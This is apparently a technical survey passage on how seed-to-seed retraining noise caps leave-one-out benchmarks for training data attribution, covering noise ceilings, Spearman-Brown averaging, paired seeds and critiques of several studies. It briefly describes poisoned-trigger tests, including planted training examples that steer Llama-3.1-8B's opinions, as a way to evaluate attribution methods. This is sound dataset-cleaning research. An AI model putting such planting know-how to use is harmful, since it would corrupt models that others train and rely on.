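How much less reliable a benchmark becomes on a larger dataset depends on the noise-to-signal ratio, the variance of the retraining noise divided by the variance of the true effects. Psychologists worked out the formula for mental tests, where a person's score also varies from one sitting to the next. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) credits it to a 1904 paper by Charles Spearman and applies it to tests that remove many training examples at once, but it also holds for removing one.

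### The attenuation formula

Take one test example and a list of training examples to remove one at a time. For each removed example z, let F(z) be its expected effect, the average over all the seeds that training might use. One retraining run gives

measured effect of z = F(z) + noise

where the noise averages to zero over seeds. Averaging R independent runs leaves F(z) unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by R. Write σ_F² for the variance of F(z) across the removed examples and σ_ε² for the variance of the noise in one run. The noise-to-signal ratio is

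λ = σ_ε² / σ_F²

The Pearson correlation between an estimator's scores and the measured effects is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The noise is unrelated to the scores, so it doesn't change the covariance. It does widen the spread of the measured effects, whose variance rises from σ_F² to σ_F²(1 + λ/R). Therefore

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

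where the true correlation is the one that the estimator would have with F(z) itself. With λ = 3 and one run per removed example, every correlation is halved. A perfect estimator scores 0.5, and one with a true correlation of 0.6 scores 0.3. Removing more examples doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the lowered value.

Retraining noise lowers every estimator's score by the same factor, so on average a noisy benchmark still ranks estimators correctly, as long as their errors are unrelated to the noise. The benchmark is much less useful for judging whether any of them is good.

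λ describes a benchmark, not a network. It depends on the test example and on which training examples the researchers remove. A list that mixes strongly helpful and strongly harmful examples, like Koh and Liang's, has a large σ_F² and so a small λ. Removing half of the training data at random also gives a large signal, and Vary and colleagues measured ratios between 0.19 and 3.43 in tests of that kind.

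### Estimating the noise ceiling from repeats

Nobody can observe F(z) directly, but λ can be estimated by measuring every effect twice with different seeds. The two sets of measurements share F(z) and nothing else, so their covariance is σ_F², while each has variance σ_F²(1 + λ). The correlation between them is

r = 1 / (1 + λ)

A perfect estimator of the expected effect would have a correlation of 1/√(1 + λ) = √r with one set of measurements, which is the noise ceiling for one run. This ceiling is higher than r because r is the correlation between two noisy sets of measurements, whereas a perfect estimator has no noise.

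Noise limits an estimator's measured correlation to the square root of r, the correlation between repeated measurements, but researchers often treat r itself as the limit. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this mistake is common in neuroscience, where researchers compare AI models with noisy brain recordings. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) makes the same mistake in data attribution, using the correlation between two rounds of leave-one-out retraining as the upper limit for its estimator. On one medical dataset, that correlation was 0.955 and the estimator scored 0.943. The correct limit was about 0.977, so the mistake made little difference. If r were 0.04, however, the mistake would put the limit at 0.04 instead of 0.2, and an estimator with a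 true correlation of 0.5 would score 0.1 and appear to beat the best possible result.

Averaging raises the ceiling. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation between two averages of R runs each, which is called the reliability of the average:

reliability = R·r / (1 + (R − 1)·r)

The noise ceiling for R runs is the square root of the reliability. Substituting r = 1/(1 + λ) gives a ceiling of 1/√(1 + λ/R), which matches the attenuation formula.

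If r is 0.04, then λ = 24, and the ceiling rises with the number of runs as follows. The last column is for an estimator whose true correlation is 0.5.

| Runs per removed example | Reliability | Noise ceiling | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 103 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 216 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

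Reaching a ceiling of 0.9 takes 103 runs per removed example, or 4,120 runs for a list of 40. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes more than twice as many, so it matters which of the two a researcher means. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models with human ratings, estimates that a reliability of 0.90, equivalent to a ceiling of 0.95, would take about 14 raters per item when people see the items out of context.

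Averaging has the same effect on real training runs. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) measured how much a model improved on individual problems in several independent rounds of further training. Differences between problems that were consistent across runs accounted for 28% or 36% of the variance in one run's gains, depending on the setting. By the formula, the ceiling for one run would be about 0.53 or 0.60. For the average of the independent runs, it was about 0.9.

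Basu, Pope and Feizi measured correlations below 0.15 on ImageNet with one retraining run per removed image. A measured correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.75 if the reliability r was 0.04, but only 0.16 if r was 0.9. They had no repeated runs from which to calculate r, so their result is consistent with either a good estimator or a poor one.

### Correcting a score instead of averaging

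If λ is known, multiplying the measured correlation by √(1 + λ/R) undoes the attenuation. Vary and colleagues make this correction by estimating the noise variance from the differences between runs with different seeds and subtracting it from the variance of the measured effects, which takes only two runs per measurement. They prove an error bound for plain averaging that shrinks as the inverse cube root of the total number of runs, even with the best split between removals and seeds. The bound for the corrected score shrinks as the inverse square root, so halving it takes about four times as many runs, compared with eight times for plain averaging.

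The correction becomes unreliable when λ is very large. For example, with λ = 24, σ_F² = 1 and two runs for each of 40 removed examples, the average of two runs has a variance of about 13, of which 12 is noise. With 40 examples, the sampling error in that variance is about 3, so the estimated signal variance after the subtraction will often be negative, even though its true value is 1. Vary and colleagues' basic algorithm returns a correlation of zero in that case. Their experiments also cap the subtraction at three quarters of the measured variance, which leaves some attenuation when λ/R is above 3. Single-example tests with large λ therefore still need many runs.

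### Why larger datasets make it worse

The influence formula has a factor of 1/n, so the estimated effect of one example shrinks as the dataset grows. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the same factor in their approximation for networks trained with random seeds. The seed noise has no such factor, and if it stays the same while the effects shrink, λ grows as n².

Suppose a benchmark on a small dataset has λ = 1. Its one-run ceiling is 0.71, and five runs per removed example bring it above 0.9. With ten times as much data and the same estimator, λ becomes 100, the one-run ceiling falls to 0.10, and raising it to 0.9 takes 427 runs per removed example.

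The n² rule is only approximate. More data may also make training runs more alike, which would reduce the noise. The effect of a memorised example depends on how many similar examples the dataset contains, and adding unrelated ones may hardly weaken it. A leave-one-out test could work even on ImageNet for the strongly linked image pairs that Feldman and Zhang found. For a typical pair, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) concludes that the true effect of removing one example can be hard to obtain.

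### How many runs it takes to detect one effect

Checking whether one particular example has any effect is a different task from ranking many examples. It means comparing the average output of models trained with the example and models trained without it. If the output has standard deviation σ between seeds and each average covers R independent runs, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/R). Setting an effect δ equal to two standard errors gives

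R = 8σ² / δ² runs per condition

If δ is 1% of σ, that comes to 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Jordan trained 60,000 identical networks, which would not be enough for even one of the two conditions. With 80,000 runs per condition, the effect is exactly two standard errors in size, so it passes a two-standard-error test only half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes about twice as many runs.

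### Paired seeds

The calculation assumes that the runs with and without the example are independent. They need not be. If both runs in a pair start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, much of the noise may be common to both and cancel when one output is subtracted from the other. If c is the correlation between the paired outputs, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − c), and the run count becomes

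R = 8σ²(1 − c) / δ²

With c = 0.99, the 80,000 runs per condition become 800.

To limit retraining noise, *LoRIF* uses the same initial weights, data order and grouping into batches for each seed's full-data run and its 50 runs with an example removed. Deleting an example from the dataset would shift later examples into different batches, so the paper deletes it from its own batch, which shrinks from eight examples to seven. *LoRIF* also turns off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and forces the software to use deterministic calculations.

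Pairing helps only while the two runs stay close. If they diverge after the removal, as Summers and Dinneen's networks did after a tiny change to one weight, c falls towards its value for unpaired runs and the benefit disappears. The *LoRIF* runs were short, 384 steps with a low learning rate, so the paired models had little time to drift apart. Pairing may help less in long training runs that start from random weights.

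Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image networks on 150 handwritten digits or 500 colour photographs and tested whether removing each training image changed the loss on each test image. When the runs started from different initial weights, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When every run started from the same weights but used a different data order, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487. For the photographs, the noise still hid most effects, even though each image was one of only 500.

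The p-values probably understate the noise. Nguyen and colleagues took the 50 models in each condition from only ten separate training runs, but their test treats the 2,500 possible pairings of models as independent measurements. The comparison between the two kinds of randomness is more informative than the p-values.

Fixing the initial weights also changes what the experiment measures. The result for the digits shows that many images have a detectable effect on networks that start from one particular set of weights, but the same images might not matter to networks that start from different weights.

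### Noise in the full-data model

The full-data loss in a leave-one-out effect is also noisy. When a researcher ranks training examples for one test example, this noise doesn't affect the correlation, because the same full-data loss enters every measurement and shifts them all by the same amount. Only the noise that differs between removed examples counts towards λ.

Using the same seeds for all the removal runs helps ranking, because a seed that happens to give a high loss does so for every removed example. Pairing each removal run with a full-data run doesn't help ranking by itself. Vary and colleagues used the same seeds in one of their experiments and subtracted each seed's average before estimating the noise variance. Using a fresh full-data run for every removed example would lose this advantage and double the noise variance.

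The error in the full-data loss doesn't cancel when a researcher pools several test examples in one scatter plot, because each test example has a different error. It also doesn't cancel when the researcher estimates the size or sign of a single effect. An error of 0.05 can make a harmful training example look helpful without changing its rank.

### Two things a score could predict

So far, the target has been the expected effect. The run-specific effect differs from it by a term that depends on the seed. For seed s,

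run-specific effect of z = F(z) + dₛ(z)

where dₛ(z) is the part that belongs to that run alone. A benchmark of the expected effect counts dₛ(z) as noise. For someone who wants to know why one particular model made a mistake, it is part of the answer.

The noise ceiling applies only to estimates of the expected effect. Suppose that the run-specific parts of the effects have 24 times the variance of the expected effects (λ = 24) and account for all the noise. A perfect estimator of one run's effects would then have a correlation of 1 with that run's effects, 0.2 with the expected effects and 0.04 with another run's effects. An influence function uses the weights of one trained model, so it could in principle track that model's effects and still look almost useless in a test that retrains with different seeds.

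Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect influence functions to partly track how a training run's final weights depend on each example. They study unrolled differentiation, which calculates this dependence by following one run step by step. They prove that its result approaches the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat, under assumptions that include a gradually falling learning rate and convergence to a minimum. On a small regression task, the predictions of the two methods reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. Networks whose training stops early may not behave this way.

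Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, target the run-specific effect. They split the error of any prediction into a reducible part, which a better estimator could remove, and an irreducible part, which comes from the randomness of training. Fixing all the random choices makes the irreducible part zero. Their method differentiates through the whole training run, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining without random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 images. The method requires smooth training, in which a small change to an example's weight in the loss has a predictable effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth and need changes first. Each test example also takes three to five times as much computing as training the model.

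A perfect run-specific estimator is more informative than a perfect estimator of the expected effect, because averaging its predictions over many seeds gives the expected effect, as Ilyas and Engstrom point out, but nobody can recover one run's effects from the average. For the same reason, averaging influence scores over several models, called an attribution ensemble, can improve results on a benchmark of expected effects. Scores from one model are also noisy, with a noise-to-signal ratio that Vary and colleagues call c. With an ensemble of E models, this noise divides the correlation by approximately √(1 + c/E), in addition to the loss from noisy retraining.

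### When the formulas fail

The derivation assumes that the noise is independent of the estimator's scores. Warm-start tests can violate this, because the scores are computed from the same trained weights that retraining starts from. Repeated runs that continue from one set of weights also share the same earlier training. The correlation between them gives a ceiling for predicting the effect of further training from those weights, which can be much higher than the ceiling for training from scratch.

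Maier and colleagues describe a similar problem with brain recordings. The simple ceiling formula assumes that every repeat contains the same underlying signal. When the repeats come from different people, each person has their own reproducible response, and standard estimates of the ceiling can be too low. Training runs with different run-specific effects are like different people in this respect.

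The noise must also have a finite variance, and in practice a few runs must be enough to estimate it. Suppose the loss on a test image is usually close to 0.1, but one run in a hundred gives the right class a probability of one in a million, for a loss of 13.8. These rare runs raise the standard deviation between seeds to about 1.4. A sample of ten seeds would miss them nine times out of ten, and the estimated ceiling would then be far too high. If the variance were infinite, λ would be undefined, and averaging would reduce the noise more slowly than the formula predicts or not at all.

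Heavy tails in the true effects cause a different problem, because a few large effects can dominate the Pearson correlation. For example, a benchmark might have 40 removed images, of which 39 have effects with a standard deviation of 0.1 and one has an effect of 5, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The single large effect supplies nearly all of σ_F², so λ is only 0.4 and the Pearson ceiling is 0.84. Among the other 39 images, λ is 25 and the ceiling is 0.2. A high Pearson correlation on this benchmark would show only that the estimator had found the image with the large effect.

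The attenuation formula is exact for Pearson correlation only. To apply it to Spearman correlation, Vary and colleagues assume that the predicted and true effects follow a joint normal distribution, in which case

Spearman correlation = (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson correlation / 2)

Under the normality assumption, a Pearson correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.19. In their tests with half of the data removed, the observed difference between the two correlations was within 0.006 of the prediction. The effects of single examples are probably much less normal, with many close to zero and a few large, so it is safer to estimate the Spearman ceiling for leave-one-out tests directly, from the rank correlation between repeats.

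## How much leave-one-out effects vary between training runs

Estimating the noise ceiling takes at least two measurements of the same leave-one-out (LOO) effects with different seeds. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) made such measurements for small image classifiers in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* and found that the effects in one network were nearly unrelated to those in another. Nguyen and colleagues later measured the effect of every training image on every test image in two small datasets, with no more than 1,000 training images in their main experiments. A single image should matter far more in a dataset of that size than in ImageNet, so noise that hides its effect in the small dataset probably hides it in larger ones too.

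### Two networks, two sets of effects

Karthikeyan and Søgaard used 1,000 training images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, and about 800 of the letters A and B from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten Latin and Cyrillic letters. Each dataset had 200 test images. They trained a simple convolutional network with weight decay, and it classified 95% to 100% of the images correctly. They then retrained it without each training image in turn, always from the same initial weights. On MNIST, this takes 1,001 training runs per seed.

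They repeated the procedure with four sets of initial weights and kept the data order fixed. For each test image, they correlated the effects of all the training images between pairs of initial weights. The average Pearson correlation was 0.043 on MNIST and 0.008 on CoMNIST. By the formula r = 1/(1 + λ), the noise-to-signal ratio λ was about 22 on MNIST and 124 on CoMNIST. At those ratios, a perfect estimator of the expected effect would correlate with a single retraining run at only about 0.21 on MNIST and 0.09 on CoMNIST. Changing the data order or the batch size instead of the initial weights gave correlations between 0.004 and 0.147.

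Given these numbers, someone who tested an influence function on this MNIST network by retraining from scratch once per image could not tell whether a score of 0.15 was a very good result.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard ran the same comparison on the scores of several estimators. Influence functions were as unstable as retraining, with correlations of 0.023 and 0.000 between networks with different initial weights. The four other estimators, which avoid the inverse Hessian, were more stable, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.96 across the two datasets. Grad-Dot is the dot product of the training image's gradient and the test image's gradient. Grad-Cos is the cosine of the angle between those gradients, so it ignores their lengths. TracIn adds up Grad-Dot scores from several points during training. Representer point selection compares the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for the two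 images.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard also counted how many of the top tenth of training images two networks had in common. For influence functions, the overlap was 26% on MNIST and 27% on CoMNIST, compared with 10% by chance, even though the correlations were close to zero. This could happen if the same images had extreme scores in every network but the sign changed from one network to the next. Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian with damping, and small changes in the damping changed the scores a lot. If a direction has slightly negative curvature, a little more damping can turn a large negative term into a large positive one.

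Changing the positions of two training images can change the influence score of one of them. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST with two data orders that differed only in the positions of the first two images of one class. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

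### Averaging over 20 runs

To address this variation, Karthikeyan and Søgaard estimated the expected effect by averaging. They trained two separate sets of 20 networks with different initial weights and data orders. They averaged each training image's score within each set, then correlated the two sets of averages. For comparison, they correlated the scores from 50 pairs of single networks. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

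| Method | MNIST, single networks | MNIST, averages of 20 | CoMNIST, single networks | CoMNIST, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO retraining | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.011 |
| TracIn | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.710 | 0.944 |
| Representer points | 0.896 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.943 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 | 0.960 | 0.532 | 0.865 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

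Averaging over runs clearly helped leave-one-out retraining on MNIST, so the images do have expected effects that are hard to see in single runs. But the correlation rose only from 0.238 with one run to 0.595 with 20, while the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.86.

The starting value of 0.238 is probably too high. It comes from networks that differed in both initial weights and data order, but the earlier tests gave 0.043 when only the initial weights varied and 0.112 when only the order varied. More randomness should lower the correlation. The formula predicts 0.595 if the single-run correlation is 0.068, which lies between the two earlier values.

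The formula also assumes one noise level, while the table averages over 200 test images whose noise levels may differ a lot. Suppose 22% of the test images had a single-run correlation of 0.95 and the others had 0.04. The average correlation would be 0.24 for single runs and only 0.57 for averages of 20, close to what Karthikeyan and Søgaard found, because images with a high correlation have little to gain from averaging. Rare runs with a very large loss could also limit the gain, because a single run usually isn't one of them but an average of 20 often includes one.

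Averaging over 20 runs raised the Spearman correlation for LOO retraining on MNIST only from 0.050 to 0.130, whereas the formula predicts about 0.51. The improvement in the Pearson correlation therefore seems to come from a few images with large effects, while the order of the rest was still mostly noise. By the square-root rule, which is only approximate for ranks, a perfect estimator would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.36 with these averages. A benchmark based on ranks would need many more runs, even with 1,000 images of two very different digits.

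On CoMNIST, the averages were as unrelated as the single runs. The letters may still have expected effects, because with a single-run correlation of 0.004, averaging 20 runs should raise the correlation only to about 0.07. Reaching 0.5 would take about 250 runs per removed image, or 200,000 for the whole dataset.

Far fewer models need to be averaged when the effects are large. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes a similar check on self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's output for that same example. The paper splits 1,000 trained models into separate sets and compares the rankings from each. The correlation between rankings quickly approaches 1 as the sets grow, and the scores vary negligibly with 500 models per set.

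On MNIST, averaging influence scores over 20 networks produced a correlation of 0.005, compared with 0.595 for averaged LOO effects. If the scores had varied between single networks because they tracked each network's run-specific effects, the two correlations should have matched. The scores therefore tracked neither the run-specific nor the average LOO effects on this network. Retraining noise can't be the reason, since computing the scores involves no retraining. The most likely cause is inverting a badly conditioned Hessian, which better damping might have improved.

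### Whether to give up on retraining

Karthikeyan and Søgaard go further and argue that LOO retraining should not be the gold standard at all. In their view, the effect of removing an example makes sense only for convex problems, which have one best solution. When an image is removed from a neural network's training set, every later state of the weights changes, so the change in loss combines the image's own effect with the effects of all the other images on a different network. They also point out that the effect of one example depends on which others are present. If two similar points hold a classifier's boundary in place, removing either one alone changes almost nothing, but removing both moves the boundary a long way.

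An example's LOO effect does depend on the other training examples, but this is also true in convex models and doesn't make the effect ill-defined. It only means that a small LOO effect is not evidence that the example is unimportant. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's argument about later weights fits badly with their own proposal. They write that averaging LOO effects over many networks would give the expected influence they recommend, though a small sample could be noisy. That noise is a reason to train more networks, and their MNIST result shows some progress with only 20.

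They nevertheless proposed a different test, which uses poisoned training images. On MNIST, they added a small pattern, called a trigger, to 100 training images of the digit 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that a network trained on this data learns to classify images with the trigger as 1. They then added the trigger to 100 test images of 0 and checked whether each estimator gave the poisoned training images more influence on these predictions than it gave the clean ones. They did the same with the letters A and B, and averaged the scores over 20 networks each time.

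All the estimators passed on MNIST. On CoMNIST, only Grad-Cos and two versions of TracIn passed, and influence functions, Grad-Dot and representer points failed. Karthikeyan and Søgaard describe the most stable methods, including Grad-Cos, as the worst performers in these tests, but their results don't support that, because Grad-Cos passed both.

Planting the poison provides a known right answer without any retraining noise. But the test is lenient because it compares averages over 100 poisoned images and 100 test images, so influence functions could pass on MNIST even though their scores for individual images were not reproducible. The test also doesn't measure the LOO effect. A network trained without one poisoned image still learns the trigger from the other 99, so each poisoned image probably has a LOO effect close to zero. An estimator that predicted LOO effects perfectly could therefore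 fail the test, and one that only detected the shared trigger would pass.

Panda and colleagues later used a similar test on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, to find training examples planted to steer the model's opinions. Finding such a group is a sensible goal when cleaning a dataset, but it can't show whether influence functions predict the effect of removing one example.

### Every training image against every test image

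Nguyen and colleagues agreed that averaging helps but argued that researchers also need to know how much each effect varies. They paired 150 training digits with 900 test images, and 500 CIFAR-10 training photographs with 500 test images, which gave 135,000 and 250,000 pairs. They used a network with two convolutional layers and removed a training image by setting its weight in the loss to zero, which leaves the other images in their original batches.

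Each condition had ten training runs, and each run supplied five copies of the network, one from each of the last five epochs. A t-test compared the average leave-one-out effect with its variation. Fixing the initial weights and varying only the batch order lowered the average p-value for these effects from 0.331 to 0.025 for the digits and from 0.692 to 0.487 for the photographs. The appendix gives 0.623 instead of 0.487 for what appears to be the same experiment.

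Leave-one-out effects were noisier in larger models. With only the batch order varying, the average p-value for the digits rose from 0.025 with two convolutional layers to 0.370 with three. It was 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger pretrained image model in which Nguyen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. There was no clear pattern with dataset size. For the two-layer network with varying initial weights, the average was 0.058 with 30 digits, 0.714 with 90 and 0.331 with 150. On the full MNIST training set, it was 0.761 over a sample of 1,000 pairs.

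This network classified 99% of its training photographs correctly but only 38% of the test photographs, so it had largely memorised the training set. Its loss on a test photograph may depend heavily on randomness in training, regardless of which image is left out.

### What the p-values measure

If an image has no effect and the test is valid, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. An average of 0.331 could then mean that about a third of the pairs have clear effects and the rest have none. Real effects can't explain the average of 0.692, because they can only pull it below 0.5. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since all nine CIFAR-10 experiments in the paper's full list have averages between 0.543 and 0.777.

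The test has two flaws that have opposite effects. It divides the variance of the loss differences by 2,500, the number of pairings, although those pairings come from only 100 networks. Even if every network were independent, this would make the standard error about seven times too small.

The five copies from one run aren't independent either. Panda and colleagues note the same problem with samples from successive training steps, which share a trend because the test loss tends to fall. If the five copies were identical, each condition would contain only ten independent networks, and the standard error would be about 16 times too small. For an image with no effect and normally distributed noise, the average p-value should be 0.5, but it would be about 0.09 with 50 independent networks per condition and 0.04 with ten.

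The same flaw undermines a check in the paper's appendix, where p-values fell as Nguyen and colleagues added more copies from each run. They interpreted this as greater stability, but going from one copy per run to five raises the number of differences from 100 to 2,500, which cuts the standard error to a fifth even if the extra copies add no information.

Something else must therefore raise the p-values. The most likely cause is that the networks trained with and without an image start from the same initial weights. If their losses rise and fall together, most of the noise cancels and the average effect is fairly precise. The test ignores this pairing and compares the average effect with the spread of all 2,500 differences, most of which are between networks with different initial weights.

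Because the two errors may cancel to a different degree in each experiment, the p-values can't be treated as significance levels. The average of 0.025 for the digits is weaker evidence than it looks, since the test could produce a value that low with no effects if the runs were unpaired. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from this average that almost every training digit consistently influences every test digit, which is more than the test can support.

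A better test would use the same training runs. For each of the ten seeds, it would average the five copies and subtract the loss with the image from the loss without it, then run a paired t-test on the ten differences. With ten seeds, it would detect only fairly large effects, but if the image had no effect, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only about 5% of the time.

### Low-noise pairs

Nguyen and colleagues found that some pairs of images had much lower p-values than others. These low-noise pairs appeared in every experiment with convolutional networks, though usually as a minority, and were almost absent for the vision transformer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers test estimators on such pairs and that users trust an influence score only when the noise is small. They say nobody should use the estimators on a dataset that has no such pairs.

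Benchmarking on removals with large, repeatable effects is a good idea in principle, because a list of them has a high noise ceiling and, unlike Koh and Liang's list, doesn't depend on the estimator's own scores.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a reliable pair as one whose effect is much larger than its standard deviation, but they select pairs with a much looser criterion, a p-value of at most 0.05. Their standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by 50, so a "low-noise" pair can have a standard deviation about 25 times as large as its average effect. Using the same runs to choose the pairs and measure their effects also adds a bias, since some pairs pass only because chance made their measured effects large. Using separate seeds for the two steps would remove this bias.

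The average effect of removing a training example can also leave out differences that matter to a user. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Both have the same expected effect, but someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, and someone who trains many networks and keeps the best should remove the second. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

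Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily one could tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. For normally distributed outcomes, this depends on the effect divided by the standard deviation of the retraining noise. An example whose effect is small relative to that noise therefore has little influence by definition, so a low signal is a valid result rather than a measurement problem. This definition suits decisions about whether to delete an example, but it doesn't help explain one model's prediction, because the example's effect in that particular run may be large.

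### Averaged scores against averaged effects

Nguyen and colleagues report that average leave-one-out effects did not correlate with the average scores of influence functions, Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos in any of their experiments. This looks like strong evidence against the estimators, since averaging should have removed much of the noise from both the effects and the scores.

How strong this evidence is depends on how much noise was left after ten runs, and measuring that would have required a second set of ten runs. If the single-run correlation was 0.043, as Karthikeyan and Søgaard found for a different MNIST network, the noise ceiling for ten runs would be about 0.56, and a good estimator should have shown a clear correlation. If it was 0.008, as on CoMNIST, the ceiling would be about 0.27, and a mediocre estimator could easily look useless. Nguyen and colleagues also computed one correlation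 over all the test images together, which adds the noise in each test image's full-data loss.

The Spearman correlations between the estimators and the LOO effects were higher for the low-noise pairs than for the whole dataset, as expected if noise was part of the problem, but they were still weak. Because the criterion for low noise lets through pairs that are mostly noise, the weak correlations could come from noise in the LOO effects, errors in the estimators, or both.

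Nguyen and colleagues also trained each finished network for one more step on a single image and measured the change in the test loss. The scores of all three estimators correlated considerably with this change. They conclude that the estimators describe a small, local change to a finished network, while retraining from scratch changes the network globally. Bae and colleagues had already reached a similar view using a different method.

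Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) base a different benchmark on this view in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They continue training the finished model, once with all the data and once without the example, and average the difference between the two results over several random data orders. Taking the difference cancels the effect of the extra training. They derive both Grad-Dot and influence functions as approximations to this quantity, without assuming that the loss is convex or that training has converged. In their tests, methods like Grad-Dot matched the benchmark well at first but worse as the extra training went on. Influence functions were more consistent but never as accurate as the simpler methods at their best.

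In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, influence scores correlated strongly with Grad-Dot scores, apart from a reversed sign that comes from the definitions. This suggests that the curvature correction made little difference in their implementation, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the inverse Hessian than it seems. Heavy damping would have that effect. Karthikeyan and Søgaard had the opposite problem, because their exact inverse made the scores vary widely from one network to the next. Neither study shows how a well-damped influence function performs against a well-averaged benchmark. Later tests with more seeds had better results. In *LoRIF*, scores and effects averaged over 50 paired seeds had Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 for two estimators on a small language model.

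### Why stable scores can be wrong

Both studies found Grad-Cos much more stable than retraining. Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured a correlation of 0.996 between its averages on MNIST, and Nguyen and colleagues found an average p-value of 0.003 for the digits, compared with 0.331 for the LOO effects. Neither number is evidence that the scores are accurate. Ranking the training images by how many pixels they share with the test image would give identical results for every seed, because it doesn't involve a network.

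Two images of the same digit probably have similar gradients in any network that has learned to recognise digits, so gradient similarity scores mostly reflect which images look alike. Koh and Liang's scores without the Hessian had the same fault. They followed the labels and missed many harmful images.

Nguyen and colleagues call Grad-Cos overconfident and warn against estimators that are far more stable than the effects they estimate. The warning is right for estimates of run-specific effects, which should vary between runs as much as the effects themselves, but wrong for estimates of the expected effect. The expected effect has a single value however noisy retraining is, so an ideal estimator of it would give the same score in every network. The only way to tell such an estimator from the pixel count, which is also the same in every network, is to compare the scores with retraining results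 averaged over many runs.

*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, reports stability scores of 0.85 for influence functions and 0.80 for TracIn across seeds and checkpoints. The two methods can still disagree about which training tasks matter most, because they define influence differently. The 0.85 score also suggests that the near-zero stability in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's networks is not a general property of influence functions.

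## Leave-one-out tests averaged over many runs

Comparing an estimator with the average of many retraining runs takes a lot of compute, but researchers have done it for a small regression network and a small language model. In both tests, the estimates agreed with the averaged leave-one-out (LOO) effects far better than chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who ran the regression test, also redefined the task to include predicting the variation between runs.

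### Predicting a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a random draw. Each seed produces one model, and the training data determine which models are likely. Distributional data attribution is the task of predicting how removing training examples shifts the distribution of models or of their outputs.

To predict the outputs of models trained without example z, a researcher trains, say, 100 models on all the data with different seeds, estimates how removing z would shift each model's output, and adds that shift to the output. This requires no retraining without z. The 100 shifted outputs are the predicted distribution, which only has to match the distribution of outputs from retrained models, not the output of any particular one.

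How influential z is depends on how one compares the two distributions. The difference between their averages is the expected effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose training examples whose removal would reduce an output's variance, and retraining confirmed the reduction. Removing such examples could make training more repeatable.

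Measuring a change in variance takes even more runs than measuring a change in the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 20 random tenths of the training data, one at a time, trained 50 models for each removal, and ranked the removals by each measure. The top two removals in the two rankings overlapped by 8% for one network and 11% for another, about the 10% expected by chance. They conclude that the two measures rank data differently. But a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%, so noise could explain much of the mismatch.

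### The concrete-strength experiment

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' evidence that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy" comes from a network that predicts the strength of concrete from eight properties of the mixture. The network has three hidden layers of 128 units, and they trained it for 580 steps on batches of 32 mixtures. For one test mixture, they removed training mixtures one at a time and retrained the network many times after each removal. They used independent seeds for the retrained and full-data models, so they did not reduce the noise by pairing runs.

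The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual models. The outputs varied a lot between seeds, and their distributions were almost the same whichever mixture was left out. The averages differed slightly, and the correlation between the predicted and actual averages rose towards 0.9 as the number of seeds increased into the hundreds.

These two results are consistent. If a perfect estimator scored 0.9 with 300 runs per removed example, the noise-to-signal ratio λ would be about 70, and the ceiling for a single run would be only 0.12. The predictions were also noisy, so the real λ was probably lower, but a good estimator would still have scored poorly in a one-run test of this network.

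The experiment convincingly demonstrates the noise problem, but it used only one test mixture, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't give the number of removed examples. If they removed only ten, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.9 would run from about 0.62 to 0.98.

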